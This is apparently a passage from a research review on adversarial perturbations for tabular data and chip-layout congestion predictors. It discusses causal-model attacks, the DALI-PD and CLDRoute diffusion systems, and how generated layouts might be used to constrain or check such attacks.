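Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Ripple Perturbations Through Structure*, object that autoencoders learn which values occur together but not which depends on which. They argue that such attacks can therefore produce rows that are statistically likely but inconsistent. Their own attack learns a structural causal model, which predicts each field from others called its parents, with no loops. When the attack changes a parent, the model updates the fields that depend on it:

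$$\delta_j=\nu_j+f_j(\tilde x_{\mathrm{parents}})-f_j(x_{\mathrm{parents}})$$

Here fⱼ predicts field j, and νⱼ is the part of the change that the attack chooses freely. One of the paper's synthetic tables follows the equations x₂ = 2x₁, x₃ = x₂ + 0.5x₁ and x₄ = tanh(x₃), apart from a little noise. If the attack raises x₁ from 1 to 1.1 and chooses no other change, x₂ rises from 2 to 2.2 and x₃ from 2.5 to 2.75. x₄ rises only from 0.987 to 0.992, because tanh levels off near 1 for large values. The row still fits the equations, but all four fields have changed instead of one, so this method also makes it harder to stay within a sparsity budget, which limits the number of changed fields.

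The attack limits how much less likely a perturbed row may be than the clean one under the learned model, and it discards rows that exceed the limit. Zhou and colleagues report better results than earlier attacks in 45 of 50 settings. The attack again uses the learned model both to generate and to check rows, which gives it an advantage if the check counts towards its score. Zhou and colleagues also use synthetic tables whose true equations are known, which allows an independent check.

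### What would carry over to layouts

Researchers have already built generators of layout data, but for other purposes. *DALI-PD* (Wu and Chhabria, 2025) generates synthetic layout maps to ease the shortage of training data in chip design. Its autoencoder compresses six maps of a layout, including cell density, wire density and power, into a code. A diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data step by step, then generates new codes, and the decoder turns them into maps. The user specifies the layout's size, clock period, share of occupied area and number of macros, and the program places the macros at random. Wu and Chhabria generated more than 20,000 samples, each in one or two seconds.

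A tester could apply the method of He and colleagues to this autoencoder by changing a layout's code until a congestion predictor fails. But this would produce maps without corresponding cells or nets, so the tester would face the inverse feature-mapping problem again and have nothing to route to find the correct congestion.

The maps also need correction. Wu and Chhabria sharpen the edges of macros after decoding, discard some results with overlapping macros, and check whether the rest have the requested share of occupied area. They keep generating samples until one passes. So a decoder trained on real layouts doesn't reliably produce maps that follow even fairly simple layout rules.

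Using an autoencoder as a check seems more practical. A tester could move cells as Holtz and Cheng do, compute the maps, pass them through the autoencoder and compare the reconstruction error with that of clean layouts and of layouts with random moves. *DALI-PD* would need retraining first, because its six maps leave out pin density, where narrow nets may have their largest effect. It was also trained on only four of CircuitNet's six designs, so a high error might come from an unfamiliar design rather than an adversarial change. Its generated layouts would be a poor reference set for CircuitNet, since they contain up to 50 macros while the training designs had at most 14.

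Thorat, Meng and colleagues (2026) use diffusion for a different task in *CLDRoute*. Their system generates congestion or rule-violation maps from maps of a placed design. It models the possible outputs for a given input, not which inputs are typical, so it can't be used to check whether a perturbed layout is in-distribution. It also generates several outputs for the same design, which shows where they differ. Large differences might serve as a warning, but an attack on the input maps could also affect this warning.

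*CLDRoute* might still resist the G-Cell attack better than earlier predictors, because two of its input maps for congestion record how much of the wiring capacity global routing uses. Those maps stay the same if moving cells within their G-Cells leaves the routing unchanged. Nobody seems to have tested this. No published study appears to have used either system, or any other layout generator, to constrain or check adversarial changes.

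For layouts, the placement tool can act as the decoder. CircuitNet's developers obtained many layouts of each design by varying the clock period, the share of occupied area and the tools' settings. An attack could search over the same settings for a layout on which the predictor fails. Each result would be a finished placement that the tester could route to find the correct answer, though it might differ from the starting layout in nearly every cell. The main drawback is time, because each CircuitNet layout takes several hours of computing, according to Wu and Chhabria. A fast generator could suggest which settings to try first.
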